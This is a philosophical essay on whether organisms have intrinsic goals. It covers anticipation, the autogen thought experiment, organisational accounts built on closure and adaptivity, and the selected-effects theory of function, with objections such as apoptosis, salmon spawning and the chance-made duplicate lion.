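The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called organisms anticipatory systems, whose behaviour depends on future states. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, point out that this can't be literally true. The organism is affected by its internal model's prediction of a future state, and that prediction exists in the present.

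A simple formula makes this clear. Let s be the organism's state now and e what it can detect of its environment now. The model M combines these into a prediction, M(s, e), and the organism's action depends on its state and the prediction:

action = f(s, M(s, e))

Everything on the right-hand side exists before the action. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a forecast acts on the forecast rather than the rain, and would take the umbrella even if the day stayed dry.

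Jaeger and colleagues apply the idea to bacteria. In simple organisms, the model is usually an inherited automatic response rather than a map or an image. A swimming bacterium in effect compares the sugar concentration now with that of a few seconds ago, so its recent past steers it. The rule "keep going while it rises" works as a forecast because, where the bacterium's ancestors lived, a rising concentration usually meant more food ahead. According to Jaeger and colleagues, such models can change either which action an organism takes or what it senses. The models can also be wrong. Abramsky and colleagues think they are never entirely right, and that their mistakes are occasionally a source of novelty.

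One might object that it isn't obvious what "anticipation" adds. The prediction is worked out from s and e, so the whole right-hand side of the formula is a function of the present state and the present environment. An observer could therefore write the bacterium's behaviour as a rule for reacting to the present, without mentioning the future.

A predictive model plainly adds something for people, who can form a prediction, compare it with what happens and revise the model. A bacterium mostly just follows its rule. Jaeger and colleagues accept that it has very little flexibility and is not aware of anything, but they still count the rule as a predictive model, which seems generous. Dynamic presupposition doesn't require a model, though. The bacterium's swimming presupposes food at the top of the gradient whether or not anything in the bacterium counts as a model, and a flame presupposes a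 supply of oxygen without predicting it.

A system can also anticipate without maintaining itself. Jaeger and colleagues regard economies as anticipatory systems that are not organisms. If somebody could predict the stock market, for example, traders would act on the predictions and the market would behave differently. It is probably best to think of anticipation as making an organism's presuppositions more likely to be true. A bacterium that swam in random directions would presuppose food just as much as a real one does, but it would find food less often.

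Abramsky and colleagues go further and suggest that life brought a new kind of time into being. Natural time, as they call it, has only a continuing present. Representational time also has a past and a future, and it exists because organisms keep traces of what has happened and predict what might happen. They insist that representational time is real, because organisms that use it have physical effects that wouldn't otherwise occur. However, those effects come from traces and predictions physically present in the organism, so one can accept everything they say about memory and prediction without adding a second kind of time.

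### Can a whole cause itself?

Dynamic presupposition addresses the worry that a later event might have to act on an earlier one. Kant's description of an organism as both cause and effect of itself raises a different worry. Even if every cause comes before its effect, it seems impossible for a thing to be responsible for its own existence.

Teufel (2009), in *Wholes that cause their parts*, turns this into an argument that organisms cannot be teleological in the way that realists about teleology claim. Part of it is the point, already mentioned, that an organism whose parts have changed is strictly speaking a different whole. Take a bacterium that starts building an enzyme at noon and finishes it at 12:20. For the bacterium to have produced part of itself, three things would have to be true:

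1. The bacterium that causes the enzyme exists before the enzyme does.
2. The bacterium that contains the enzyme at 12:20 is the same whole as the one that caused it. Otherwise one thing has produced part of another thing, and nothing has produced itself.
3. Nothing is a cause of itself.

Teufel argues that they can't all be true. If the bacterium existed before the enzyme and is strictly the same whole afterwards, then the enzyme is one of the parts that make this whole what it is, and by causing the enzyme the bacterium has helped to cause itself. If instead the bacterium came first and did not cause itself, then the bacterium at 12:20 is a different whole, and what is left "walks and quacks like good old mechanism". The only way to keep the bacterium the same and avoid self-causation is to treat the whole that does the causing as something other than the sum of its parts, but then it isn't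 clear what this extra thing is or how it could act on a cell.

The philosopher Peter McLaughlin had already proposed treating an organism as one whole extended through time, roughly as a football match is one match although its two halves consist of different events. Teufel objects that this makes the whole the same in name only. He has a point, because giving two things a single name doesn't make them one thing. Something about the bacterium at noon and the bacterium at 12:20 has to make them stages of the same organism.

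In Cuciniello's view, a present organisation can presuppose a future state through the lasting relations between its constraints. She describes these relations over a period long enough for every constraint in the cell to have acted, and treats the network of dependencies as a single block, regardless of which constraint acted first. She accepts that the organism then causes itself, and regards this as a scientifically respectable version of what Kant said.

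She seems to be right about sameness, but we need not accept self-causation. The ribosomes in a cell at noon help to produce later ribosomes, by way of enzymes and the membrane, but no ribosome helps to produce itself. The dependence is circular only when we describe it in terms of kinds of constraint, such as ribosomes in general. If we follow particular molecules through time, the circle becomes what Abramsky and colleagues call a spiral, in which each turn leads to the next.

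A defender of intrinsic goals can therefore drop the demand that an organism remain strictly the same whole. Hardly anything meets that demand, since even a person fails it with every breath. The defender must then concede to Teufel that a cell is a mechanism in which earlier things cause later ones. But a mechanism can still have activities that succeed only if it later exists in working order, which is all that dynamic presupposition requires.

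A further question is what makes a later organism the same one when the relations between its constraints change too. DiFrisco and Mossio, whose proposal Cuciniello discusses, require only an unbroken causal process that leads from one closed organisation to the next. This allows a tadpole and a frog to be the same animal. But Bich and Skillings hold that a developing animal's goal is to maintain its current organisation, not to become an adult. If that is its goal, a tadpole seems to work against it, because its own regulatory systems reliably destroy its gills and tail.

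Dynamic presupposition helps a little here. Breaking down the gills can contribute to the animal's survival only if its lungs will work, so the present activity presupposes a future organisation that differs from the present one. But this states only what metamorphosis needs in order to succeed, not why a healthy tadpole should turn into a frog. Rama, another critic whom Cuciniello discusses, concludes that self-maintenance can't explain development and that biologists need a separate account of it.

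### The autogen

If enzymes need ribosomes and ribosomes need enzymes, it is hard to see how either could have come first. Hofmeyr calls this the starting problem. A new cell avoids it by inheriting a working set of parts from its parent, but the earliest living things had no parents. In *Origins of biological teleology*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024) describe a much simpler system, which they call an autogen, that could have arisen from ordinary chemistry. They think it shows how something physical can stand for an end before that end comes about.

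The autogen is a thought experiment, although its authors describe the chemistry in enough detail for someone to try to make one. It works like a virus that doesn't need a host. It involves two catalysts, c and f, which make each other out of raw materials a and d in the surrounding water:

- f turns a into c, plus a by-product.
- c turns d into f, plus a by-product g.
- Molecules of g stick together and form a closed shell.

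On its own, the pair of catalysts would multiply quickly for a while, but the molecules would drift apart and the reactions would die out. Shell-building alone would also stop, because it needs a high concentration of g and uses it up. In the autogen, the catalysts keep producing g for the shell, and the shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart. Since g forms wherever the catalysts are active, shells tend to enclose some of them.

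Once the shell closes, the reactions inside the autogen stop. If the shell later breaks open in water that contains a and d, the catalysts start working again, more g forms, and a new shell closes around them. After enough rounds of damage and repair, every molecule might be new, but there would still be two catalysts that make each other and a shell that keeps them together. García-Valdecasas and Deacon call this lasting arrangement, in which the processes depend on each other, a "hologenic constraint".

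They claim that the arrangement gives the autogen a target. A target, in their sense, is a state that can be reached only by working against what things tend to do by themselves, as when someone lifts a book from the floor to a shelf. A "terminal" state is one that things reach without such work, as when sugar spreads evenly through a cup of tea. They argue that a hurricane has no target because it runs down the energy differences that drive it and so ends itself. Each of the autogen's two processes would also run until it was exhausted, but each prevents the other from getting that far.

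García-Valdecasas and Deacon also claim that the arrangement represents its own future, and they compare it to a recipe. A recipe narrows down what the cook does enough to produce roughly the right kind of cake, without specifying where every crumb will be. Similarly, having c, f and g close together narrows down what the chemistry will do after the shell breaks, so that the same arrangement will probably form again. The end is a general type of arrangement, not a particular future object. This idea is useful because an arrangement of that type can exist now, before the future shell does.

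It is less clear that the present arrangement represents the later one. García-Valdecasas and Deacon say they use the word only in the sense in which biologists say that a stretch of DNA represents a protein. But DNA is a separate molecule from the protein, and a cell has machinery that reads the DNA to build it. The autogen has no separate record and nothing that reads one. Its present arrangement makes a similar one more likely later. That is enough to show that an end can have a counterpart in the present without a mental image or a cause from the future, but "represents" suggests more.

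The autogen also doesn't fit neatly into Bickhard's categories. After the shell closes, it can last in isolation for a long time without upkeep, which makes it more like an atom than a flame. It starts to repair itself only when it breaks, and then it can respond in only one way. No part of it detects the damage and selects a response, although García-Valdecasas and Deacon say it discriminates between being damaged and being intact. The break itself lets in the raw materials. Still, its activity has dynamic presuppositions. If the shell breaks in water that contains no a or d, or in a current that sweeps the catalysts apart, no new shell will form and the autogen will be permanently lost.

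### Parts that wear out at different speeds

A cell can't sit idle as an autogen can, because its parts are always wearing out. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue in *A Matter of Time* that this is why organisms anticipate. Constraints act, decay and are replaced at different speeds, so a cell can persist only if these processes stay coordinated.

When parts decay and take time to replace, a system that maintains them without a break has to do things whose benefit lies in the future. Suppose a cell has a single copy of a vital enzyme, which works for 60 minutes and then falls apart, and that building a replacement takes 20 minutes. If the cell waited for the enzyme to fail, it would have to survive for 20 minutes without it. To avoid this gap, it must start building the replacement by minute 40, while the old enzyme still works. This work benefits the cell only from minute 60 onwards,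 if the cell still exists then.

López-Díaz and Gershenson formalise this by giving each process in Hofmeyr's fabrication-assembly model a characteristic delay, τ, and adding a chain from external signals to internal signals to responses. They then redraw the circular diagram as a network spread out over time. For example, the process that turns raw materials into components at time t + τ depends on the materials available at that time and on the catalysts the cell had at time t. Each part of the circle affects the next after a delay, so the network contains no loops and no arrow in it points back in time. This fits the reply to Teufel that dropped self-causation, since the dependence is circular in the timeless diagram but not among the events.

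They conclude that anticipation is not "a mysterious reversal of causality". An organism's present state, including traces of its past, makes some futures more likely than others, and can do so before a disturbance has had its full effect.

Different speeds are not enough for anticipation, though. The thick stone walls of a church warm slowly during the day and release their heat at night, so their present state makes a warm evening more likely, but we wouldn't say that the church anticipates the evening. López-Díaz and Gershenson would agree, because they apply their account only to systems that already produce and maintain their own constraints, which a church does not do. They also admit that their network is only one acceptable way of turning the circular diagram into a probabilistic model, and that agency does not follow automatically from it.

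For agency, they require the organism to use its anticipation to adjust how it deals with its surroundings. Without sensing and responding, the system in their model can still maintain itself, but it no longer counts as an agent. The enzyme example supports this requirement. A cell could avoid the gap just by making the enzyme at a steady rate, regardless of its surroundings. It would always be acting ahead of its needs, and its activity would presuppose its own future, but it wouldn't be predicting anything.

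## Why should staying in existence count as the organism's goal?

Saying that a bacterium fails when it swims towards an imitation sugar and starves assumes that the swimming was supposed to keep it alive. Swimming usually does help keep bacteria alive, but many things have effects that help them last, and people don't normally call those effects goals. Aluminium, for example, reacts with air to form a thin layer of oxide that protects the metal underneath from further corrosion. If someone scratches the layer, a new one soon forms. But the aluminium is not trying to protect itself, and it has not failed at anything if it corrodes through.

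Organisms have many effects that are plainly not goals, such as the thumping noise a heart makes as it pumps blood. Defenders of intrinsic goals therefore need a reason to single out the effects that keep an organism in existence. They also need to show that these effects come with a norm, meaning a standard by which the organism's activity can succeed or fail.

### From conditions of existence to norms

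Mossio and Bich try to do both in one argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An organism's activity helps to maintain the conditions that the organism needs in order to exist.
2. The organism must act in certain ways, because otherwise it would cease to exist.
3. So it matters to the organism itself, and not just to an observer, whether it acts in those ways.
4. The conditions of the organism's existence are therefore the norms of its activity, and its existence is its goal.

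The first step is true of organisms because they have closure of constraints. A sheet of aluminium lacks closure because its oxide protects the metal, but nothing in the sheet makes new metal.

The argument does give a good reason to single out some effects over others. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, quotes Mossio and the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, who say that one can answer the question "Why does S exist?" with "Because it does Y". The heart's pumping partly explains why the heart still exists, since the blood it pumps feeds the heart's own muscle. The thumping sound it makes does not help explain this. The difference doesn't depend on what an observer finds interesting.

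It is harder to see where the norm comes from. The first two steps state causal facts, and the "must" in the second is only conditional. A lake must take in as much water as it loses or it will dry up, but a lake that dries up has not made a mistake. In an organism the dependence is circular, so a cell that stops making membrane soon loses the machinery for making it. But this is another causal fact, and it isn't obvious why circular causation should produce a standard when linear causation does not. Cuciniello defends much of the organisational account but calls this part contentious and declines to defend it.

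A defender could fill the gap by adding that existing is good for an organism. That would make the third step true, but it brings in a value that the causal description does not contain, and the account was supposed to explain such values in terms acceptable to natural science. Alternatively, the defender could treat the last step as a definition, so that "norm" just means a condition that a self-maintaining system must meet by its own activity to continue existing.

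The definition does have content. A bacterium's organisation fixes the conditions it has to meet, and the bacterium can fail to meet them even when nobody is watching, just as arsenic is poisonous to rats whether or not anyone wants the rats to live. But the definition gives nobody a reason to want the bacterium to succeed. A tuberculosis bacterium, for example, meets its norms by multiplying in a patient's lungs. On this reading, the argument supports a thin kind of success and failure, and much of the rest of the dispute is about whether that is enough for a goal.

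### How the theory of autopoiesis changed sides

Maturana and Varela at first excluded goals from their theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, and in the early 1970s they called organisms machines without purpose. According to García-Valdecasas, they distinguished two levels of explanation. On the operational level, a biologist describes which processes in a cell cause which others. On the symbolic level, an observer describes the same processes in terms of purpose and function. If a biologist says that the membrane is there to hold the cell together, the membrane does hold the cell together, but the purpose is only part of the biologist's description.

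Mossio and Bich trace this rejection to two theories of purpose current at the time. One explained purpose through a genetic program, but Maturana and Varela thought it arbitrary to make the genome alone responsible for what the whole network does. The other explained it through evolutionary history, which they thought irrelevant to how an individual organism works. Neither objection applies to grounding purpose in the network itself, and Maturana and Varela came close to doing so when they wrote that autopoietic systems subordinate all their changes to maintaining their own organisation.

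Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 article, published after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have intrinsic purposes and that organic life could not exist without them. They drew mainly on Jonas's reading of metabolism. They even claimed that the concept of causality derives from the purposiveness of living things, not the other way round.

Varela had changed his view of whether one can understand such a system without the concept of purpose, but the theory's description of self-production had hardly changed. His turn therefore looks more like a reinterpretation than a discovery, and even sympathetic readers thought a step was missing. Di Paolo (2005) tried to supply it in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. He thought the return of purpose was timely, but wanted to arrive at it from a purely descriptive account of what organisms do instead of assuming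 it at the start.

### Better, worse and merely alive

Di Paolo argued that self-production by itself gives an organism only an all-or-nothing norm, because a system either produces itself or does not. Suppose a cell dies if its energy reserve falls below 10 units. One cell has 80 units, and another has 14 and is losing 2 a minute. Both are producing themselves, so by this norm both are doing equally well, although the second will die in two minutes unless something changes. Barrett describes the original theory as "purely proscriptive". It rules out whatever would destroy the system but doesn't rank anything else.

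Di Paolo thinks an organism also needs adaptivity for anything to be better or worse for it. Adaptivity is the capacity to respond differently to tendencies that lead towards the limits of what the organism can survive and tendencies that lead away from them, and to turn the dangerous ones back in time. Those limits mark the edge of its viability region, the set of states from which it can still keep itself in existence. If the cell with 14 units is adaptive, the fall in its reserve triggers a response while it is still alive, such as breaking down stored fat or swimming elsewhere, whereas a cell without adaptivity carries on as before and dies.

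Adaptivity means that a system acts differently when it is in danger than when it is safe. This is a reason to say that one state is worse for the cell, and not only in the eyes of an observer. An observer could rank the two cells even without adaptivity, just as anyone can see that a candle with a centimetre of wax left is closer to going out than a new one, but the candle burns the same way in either case.

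Barandiaran and Moreno similarly argue that a basic metabolism may be enough to explain the origin of purposes and norms, but that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that works partly independently of the metabolism it regulates. On this view, a cell that maintained itself without regulating anything would have a goal, but could only reach it or miss it.

Barrett thinks these additions still leave it unclear whether value for an organism consists only in avoiding destruction or in something more positive. A bacterium in a rich broth may swim towards an even richer part, although it is nowhere near starving. If all its norms come from the limits of survival, it is hard to explain why the richer part should be better for it, except that a larger reserve might help later.

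Adaptivity is also not enough for an intrinsic goal. An autopilot can detect that an aircraft is approaching a stall and correct its course, and it would be destroyed along with the aircraft if it failed. But the autopilot is not precarious. A system is precarious if its parts and processes would decay once the whole stopped maintaining them, and an autopilot's circuits stay much as they were even after years switched off. Mossio and Bich make the same point about rocks and computers, whose parts remain intact when the whole is broken up. Most organisms can't be switched off and preserved in this way, since a cell that stops working begins to fall apart.

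Precariousness therefore strengthens the claim that the organism would otherwise cease to exist. This is true of an autopilot only in an occasional emergency, but it is true of an active cell all the time, so nearly everything the cell does counts for or against its survival. But precariousness alone cannot supply the norm, because a flame is precarious too. Precariousness also varies a great deal. A bacterial spore can lie dormant for years and then start growing again. Either the spore has no goal while dormant, which seems odd, or a defender of this view has to judge precariousness over the organism's whole life rather than at each moment.

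### Who benefits?

García-Valdecasas argues that the organisational account leaves out the beneficiary that any purpose needs. In his view, which he traces to Aristotle, a thing has a purpose only if it serves the good of somebody or something. If the account doesn't identify whose good the activity serves, it cannot specify which norms the activity has to meet.

García-Valdecasas illustrates this with three molecules. A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of more A. Together they form an autocatalytic set, which produces itself much as Maturana and Varela described, except that it has no boundary. But nothing in the set seems to benefit. The new molecules of A are not the ones that started the process, and the "set" that persists is only an abstraction. He suspects that nothing in a closed network of constraints benefits either,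 unless some higher-order constraint makes the network a single individual.

This example is awkward for Mossio and Bich. Each molecule in the set seems to act as a constraint on the production of the next, so the set looks closed by their definition. They mention autocatalytic sets as abstract models of closure, and they say that a real chemical network that achieved closure would have an intrinsic goal. They add that such a network would probably have to be so complex that it was already on the edge of life. That may be true of anything that could keep going in a real environment, but it doesn't follow from their definition.

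García-Valdecasas also objects that the account confuses a necessary condition with a purpose. Hearts are necessary for circulation, but they are also necessary for heart attacks, which are not their purpose. This objection is weaker, because circulation helps to maintain the heart and a heart attack does not, so closure already distinguishes the two.

His own solution is the theory behind the autogen, a system in which two chemical processes keep each other from running to exhaustion. He says the beneficiary is the individual whole that results, but this whole is what the processes keep in existence. If its persistence counts as a benefit, it is hard to see why the persistence of a cell's closed organisation should not. He anticipates the objection that he has assumed benefit instead of explaining it, and replies that a theory has to account for benefit physically in any case, but this does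 not explain why persistence is a benefit. His theory is also not the only one that can offer a higher-order constraint. As Cuciniello explains, defenders of the organisational account also describe regulatory constraints that control the other constraints and hold the organism together.

García-Valdecasas makes a stronger point when he asks which individual the norms belong to. Mossio and Bich think both a multicellular organism and its cells have closure, and they allow that symbioses and ecosystems might have it too. Each would then have its own goal. The same event can help one of these systems persist and help destroy another, so it would be a success by one system's norms and a failure by the other's.

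### Organisms that destroy themselves

The fingers of a human embryo are at first joined by tissue, and they separate as the hand forms because the cells between them die. These cells take themselves apart with their own enzymes, in a process called apoptosis, or programmed cell death. Cuciniello cites the philosopher Philippe Huneman, who observes that we can make sense of which cells die only by taking the whole organism as the norm.

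A defender can say that these deaths are failures for the cells and successes for the embryo. That is consistent, but it is strange to say that a cell's only goal is to exist when its own organisation so reliably destroys it. A defender could also reply that perhaps a cell inside a body is not independent enough to have a goal of its own. Apoptosis in the hand would then not be a counterexample, but this reply contradicts the claim that such cells have closure and that anything with closure has a goal.

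It also doesn't help with organisms that aren't part of a larger body. Some bacteria infected by a virus destroy themselves before it can multiply, which protects their relatives nearby. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims upriver, spawns and dies. By the argument from conditions of existence, the salmon's last journey looks like a failure. Most biologists would instead say that a salmon fails if it stays in the sea and never spawns.

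Some defenders respond by extending the system over time. Saborido and colleagues, whose work Cuciniello discusses, argue that reproduction contributes to an organisation that maintains itself across generations. Spawning then helps to maintain that organisation, but the salmon itself does not persist. Mossio and Bich, moreover, distinguish their account from evolutionary ones on the grounds that evolutionary accounts attribute goals to a lineage rather than to an individual organism. If the lineage is the system that maintains itself, the salmon's own existence looks like a means to the lineage's persistence.

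It would be simpler to accept survival as one goal among several, but the argument from conditions of existence provides only the goal of survival. Rama, according to Cuciniello, treats development, maintenance and reproduction as separate goals and warns against reducing any of them to another. This view fits the salmon well, since it has to survive for years before it can spawn. But a salmon that never spawned would not cease to exist as a result, so something other than the conditions of its existence must explain why not spawning is a failure.

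### Habits and play

Many animals also do things that have little to do with survival or reproduction. A kitten chasing a piece of string succeeds if it catches the string, whether or not the chase makes it a better hunter later. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama regard this possibility of doing well or badly as characteristic of intentional behaviour. The kitten's success is not the same as staying alive, and a person on hunger strike can succeed at something that works directly against staying alive.

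The argument can extend to habits if we treat them as self-maintaining patterns in their own right. A habit fades if it is not repeated, and each repetition makes the next more likely. So a habit, like a cell, lasts partly because of its own effects. This would explain how behaviour could have norms that do not come from metabolism, and why those norms sometimes conflict with metabolic ones. For example, each cigarette helps to maintain a smoking habit while damaging the smoker.

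However, Garson points out that panic attacks can maintain themselves in a similar way, because fear speeds up the heart and a racing heart increases the fear. Few people would conclude that the heart ought to race so that the panic can continue. If persistence is enough for a norm, the panic has norms too, so the extension needs a further criterion to distinguish patterns that belong to the person's goals from those that merely happen to the person.

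Play is a different problem, because much of it does not aim at its own continuation. Checkmate ends a game of chess, and a player who avoided it to make the game last longer would have misunderstood what she was supposed to do. Her goal depends on the rules and on her wanting to win, and nothing needs either of these to continue existing. Survival may well have been the first goal of living things, and players do have to be alive, but explaining the goals of chess in terms of survival would take a further theory.

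### A way of studying organisms

Because so many systems overlap, a biologist has to choose which one to study. Someone studying a dying cell can ask what went wrong with it or how its death helped shape the hand. This gives some support to the followers of Kant who think that purpose is only a way of studying organisms. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* lists Breitenbach, Lewens, and Desmond and Huneman among those who still hold such a view. According to Cuciniello, Breitenbach argues that biologists need the idea of purpose to see themselves as studying a tree or a bird's eye rather than just a heap of matter, even if a complete explanation of how it works would mention only mechanisms.

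How biologists work seems to fit this. Cuciniello notes that evolutionary biologists often begin by asking what a trait is for and end by describing how selection favoured it. Developmental biologists ask what a process is directed at, then describe the genes and signals that guide it. In both cases, they refer to a purpose in the question but not in the answer.

The philosopher Denis Walsh argues that some events need to be explained by both their mechanism and their goal. When the food around the bacterium *E. coli* changes, certain proteins bind to its DNA and alter which sugars it can digest. Chemistry explains how they do this. According to Walsh, the goal explains why the organism would have reached the same result by other means if circumstances had been different. Similarly, if a person loses a kidney, the remaining one grows and takes over much of the lost work.

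As a follower of Kant can point out, there is a mechanism behind every one of these adjustments. But the organism's many different mechanisms also tend towards the same result, and they would do so even if there were no biologists. Biologists choose which system to ask about, much as a fire investigator and an insurer may pick out different causes of one fire without inventing them. More biology probably won't settle the rest of the disagreement, since both sides can accept every causal claim and still differ over whether the result deserves to be called a goal.

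### Existence, or these conditions of existence?

Even those who accept that staying in existence counts as the organism's goal have not always agreed about what that goal is. Cuciniello found that defenders of the organisational account sometimes identify the goal with the organism's existence in general and sometimes with the particular conditions on which its existence now depends. Mossio and Bich, for example, write both that an organism's goal and its existence are the same thing and that the goal is the set of conditions that its activity maintains.

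Whether an organism's goal is to exist or to maintain a particular set of conditions matters when the organism changes. Suppose an animal is born with only two legs but can still move around and feed itself. If its goal is to exist, it is succeeding, and any rearrangement of its muscles that helps it walk is part of that success. Cuciniello gives the example of a two-legged goat and describes a view on which viability is the only norm, so this goat is no more defective than any other. If the goal is instead to maintain a particular set of conditions, then a change in those conditions changes the goal, and the change itself need not have been aimed at anything.

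Cuciniello thinks the ambiguity has caused few problems so far because most of the account's defenders had a stable organisation in mind. In what she calls the minimal model, an organism keeps the same core relations between its constraints throughout. It absorbs small disturbances and compensates for larger ones, as when one kidney grows after the other is lost. If a disturbance is too great, one constraint fails and causes others to fail in turn. Since the organisation that exists and the conditions it maintains stay the same, it makes no difference which of them one calls the goal.

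She argues that this model is compatible with natural science because it treats the whole organism as nothing more than the relations between its constraints. But the model succeeds because its scope is so narrow. It is in effect a theory of physiology, which explains how a working body keeps working but cannot account for an organism that turns into something quite different.

A second version, the regulative model, gives a larger role to constraints that control other constraints. In the minimal model, an organism sets its goal and pursues it in the same activity. According to the philosopher Leonardo Bich, regulation separates setting the goal from pursuing it. Regulatory systems establish which conditions the organism should maintain, and the rest of the organism achieves them. Since regulation can switch between sets of conditions or bring about new ones, this model can treat the development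 of an embryo or a tadpole as something the organism does, not merely something that happens to it.

The wider scope creates new problems. If a tadpole's goal is always to maintain its current organisation, it can grow up only by failing at that goal, which Cuciniello calls "successfully failing". It is also unclear when the goal begins. The philosopher of biology Laura Nuño de la Rosa points out that a fertilised egg is a well-integrated cell, but that in its first divisions each new cell behaves largely according to its own internal mechanisms, and for a while the embryo can still split into twins. An integrated organism that maintains itself as a whole appears only later. Bich and Skillings answer that the early divisions are the reproduction of single cells, and that development begins only when those cells form one integrated system. Their answer is consistent, but it excludes much of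 what embryologists study from development.

Nuño de la Rosa and Rama prefer to say that a developing organism is directed towards a future state, as Aristotle held. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?*, insist that anyone who prefers this conception of purpose to Kant's must defend it, and Cuciniello agrees. She takes neither side because she thinks both approaches face the same difficulty, which is that if development has a direction, something must specify in advance which outcomes are right.

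In the regulative model, the regulatory systems set the organism's goals. But these systems work partly independently of the constraints they regulate, so the present circle of dependence does not determine how they ought to work. Defenders of the model often explain the systems' settings as products of evolution. Cuciniello points out that the organism's goals would then come from natural selection by way of regulation, making it unclear in what sense they were intrinsic. She tentatively suggests that organisms help to direct the evolution that shapes their goals, and that the system with the purpose may therefore be larger and older than any one organism, perhaps a whole lineage. This would keep the source of the goals inside a living system, but it is quite different from the claim that each organism's goal is its own continued existence.

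## Do organisms get their goals from natural selection instead?

Defenders of the organisational account who explain an organism's regulatory settings by its evolution are relying on a rival theory, the selected-effects account. It holds that a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for doing in the organism's ancestors. A lion's kidneys are for filtering blood because earlier lions whose kidneys filtered blood survived to have cubs, which inherited similar kidneys. How the living lion maintains itself has no bearing on what its kidneys are for. The philosophers Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan developed the account independently in the early 1980s. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) criticises theories of this type but describes them as the mainstream.

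The account is mainly about traits, but it extends to behaviour and so to goals. When a lion stalks a zebra, its goal is to catch it because selection favoured stalking as a way to catch prey. On this view, an organism's goals come from its ancestors' interactions with past environments.

### What history can explain

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a rough version of her definition. A thing has the "proper function" of doing F if it meets one of two conditions:

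1. It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
2. Something else produced it as a means of getting F done, and getting F done was a proper function of that producer.

A lion's heart meets the first condition. A lion's memory of where a particular waterhole is could meet the second. No ancestor had that memory, but it comes from a learning mechanism that selection favoured for guiding lions to things like water.

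The account avoids backward causation in its own way, by explaining a trait through its past effects. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, although a zebra has its stripes before they deter anything. Garson explains that stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than stripeless ones, which is part of why zebras have stripes today.

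It also explains how an organ can malfunction. A heart has the function of pumping because of its history, so it still has that function when disease leaves it unable to pump. Millikan points out that even if most mating displays failed to attract a mate, attracting one would still be their function.

Several cases that are hard to explain on the organisational account are easy to explain if goals come from natural selection. Selection favoured the salmon's last journey because it led to spawning, even though the journey kills the fish, so a salmon that never spawns has failed. The cells that die between an embryo's fingers are doing what selection favoured, because the same cell deaths helped earlier embryos grow usable hands.

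Millikan also argues that we need history to say what counts as normal circumstances. A mouse runs away from cats under normal conditions, but not when it is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. Millikan suggests that normal conditions are something like those in which fleeing actually helped earlier mice survive. They must be specific to mice, because conditions that are normal for a shark would drown a mouse. They can't be the average conditions for mice, because if someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the remaining mouse would explode under average conditions. And they can't be the best conditions for a mouse's survival, because those would include a world without cats. If Millikan is right, past environments help to determine what an organism's behaviour is for.

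### The lion with no ancestors

Suppose that stray molecules come together by chance and form a lion that is identical, molecule for molecule, to a lion in the zoo. Both lions' hearts pump blood, and both lions get hungry and would stalk a zebra. But the new lion's heart is not a copy of any earlier heart, so according to the selected-effects account it is not for pumping, and the new lion's stalking is not for catching prey. If the same valve tears in both hearts, only the zoo lion's heart counts as malfunctioning on this account.

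Bickhard presents this result as strongly counter-intuitive. In the organisational account, the two lions have the same goal because they maintain themselves in the same way.

Millikan, who discusses a duplicate of a person, accepts the odd result. She compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold, because it has enough marks of purpose to fool even sophisticated people but lacks what normally lies behind them. Her definition is meant to work like the definition of water as H₂O, which says what water is and not how people recognise it. What people would say about imaginary cases therefore counts for little, and in the real world nothing nearly as complex has ever arisen by chance. (Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends the same account but thinks that Millikan was wrong to give up on analysing the concept of function.)

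The comparison with fool's gold isn't very convincing. Gold and fool's gold behave differently because they have different chemical structures, and a chemist can tell them apart, but no examination could distinguish the two lions. For the comparison to hold, ancestry would have to be as fundamental to purpose as atomic structure is to gold, which Bickhard denies.

Millikan also says that the duplicate falls under no norms, because nothing could make any of its parts defective. Bickhard can answer that the rest of the duplicate's body still needs its blood pumped, which gives the heart a standard to meet.

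Millikan's account also has an awkward consequence for the next generation. Suppose that a male and a female lion both appeared by chance and then had cubs. The cubs' hearts would be copies of hearts whose pumping had helped bring the cubs into existence, so they would seem to meet her first condition. Pumping would then be the function of the cubs' hearts but not of their parents' hearts.

Garson replies in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function* that the main rival theories can't give functions to an instant lion either. The philosopher Christopher Boorse, for example, defines a trait's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction. Neander objected that if a disease disabled a trait in every member of a species, the disabled trait would be typical and so would no longer count as diseased. Boorse answered by measuring what is typical over a long period of the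 past, perhaps millennia, but an instant lion has no past. Conley (2025) argues in *Functions and History* that Garson misinterprets the theories he criticises. Bickhard's theory isn't one of them, and it doesn't depend on what is typical. If a pollutant destroyed the kidneys of every living lion, each lion's body would still need something to filter its blood.

### Does ancestry make any difference now?

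Bickhard's more general objection is that having a selected function can't affect what either lion does, since the two are physically identical. He calls such functions epiphenomenal, meaning they have no effects of their own. A kidney's history explains how it came to exist, but that history is not part of how it works.

Garson compares functions to other properties that depend on history, such as being someone's sister or being a volcanic mountain. A woman really is someone's sister, even if this makes no difference to what she is doing now. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) grants that selected functions lack the relevant causal power but argues that they can still help physiologists explain how bodies operate. According to Mossio and colleagues, defenders of selected effects also say that theories about an organism's present features can't distinguish functions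 from accidental benefits, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses.

These replies are reasonable for the functions of organs but less satisfying for goals, because we expect an organism's goal to have something to do with what is happening in it now. But Bickhard's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a dynamic presupposition doesn't cause anything either. He can say only that the standard depends on an organisation at work in the bacterium today.

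Bickhard also argues that the selected-effects account is circular. Before selection could favour kidneys for filtering blood, some early kidney had to help an organism by filtering a little of its blood. Calling this helpful already implies that it was good for the organism. If so, selection can't be the source of norms, and Bickhard thinks they come from contributions to self-maintenance.

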